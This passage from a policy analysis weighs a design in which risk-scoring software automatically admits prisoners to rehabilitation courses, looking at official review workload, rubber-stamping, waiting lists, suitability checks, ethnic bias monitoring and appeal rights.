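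The staff time needed depends on how carefully officials review each case. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the software would admit 380 and send 620 to an official. At half an hour each, these reviews would take 310 hours, or nearly nine weeks of one person's work. Full reviews like Ryan's would take eight times as long.

The most likely failure is that busy officials approve whatever the software suggests. If they changed 3.2% of results, as staff in Catalonia did, they would alter about 20 decisions in those 310 hours, and some of the changes would be mistakes. The service would have spent considerable money recreating a nominal sign-off, while telling people that a human had considered their cases.

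Automatic admission can also harm people the software never refuses. If officials admitted one in ten of the 620, there would be 442 people for 380 places, so either 62 people would have to wait or the service would have to raise the threshold for automatic admission. A person who is still waiting when he leaves prison has in effect been refused, so the rule should require an official to consider him while he still has time to finish the course.

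A high score does not show that a course is suitable. The record may be wrong, or the person may need drug treatment instead. Staff would still have to meet him before the course started, and he should be able to decline a voluntary place. If staff then decided that the course was wrong for him, the design would allow them to refuse him a place, because a human would have made the decision.

Officials would have discretion only over people below the threshold, so any favouritism would be confined to those cases. The service would have to compare officials' decisions by ethnicity, because officials might act like the Kentucky bail judges, who were less willing to accept leniency for Black defendants. It could also set a deadline, such as ten working days, after which a person would join the waiting list unless an official had refused them. Delay alone would then not keep anyone off the list,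 although a badly understaffed prison might fill its courses with people nobody had assessed.

The design makes most sense for life prisoners past their tariff, who have enough at stake to justify several hours of careful review. For people like Ryan, checking the data before every refusal and reviewing cases that narrowly miss the cut-off, plus a sample of the rest, would probably achieve more with the same staff. But the software would still refuse some people without human review, so they would need the notice and appeal that Ryan had.
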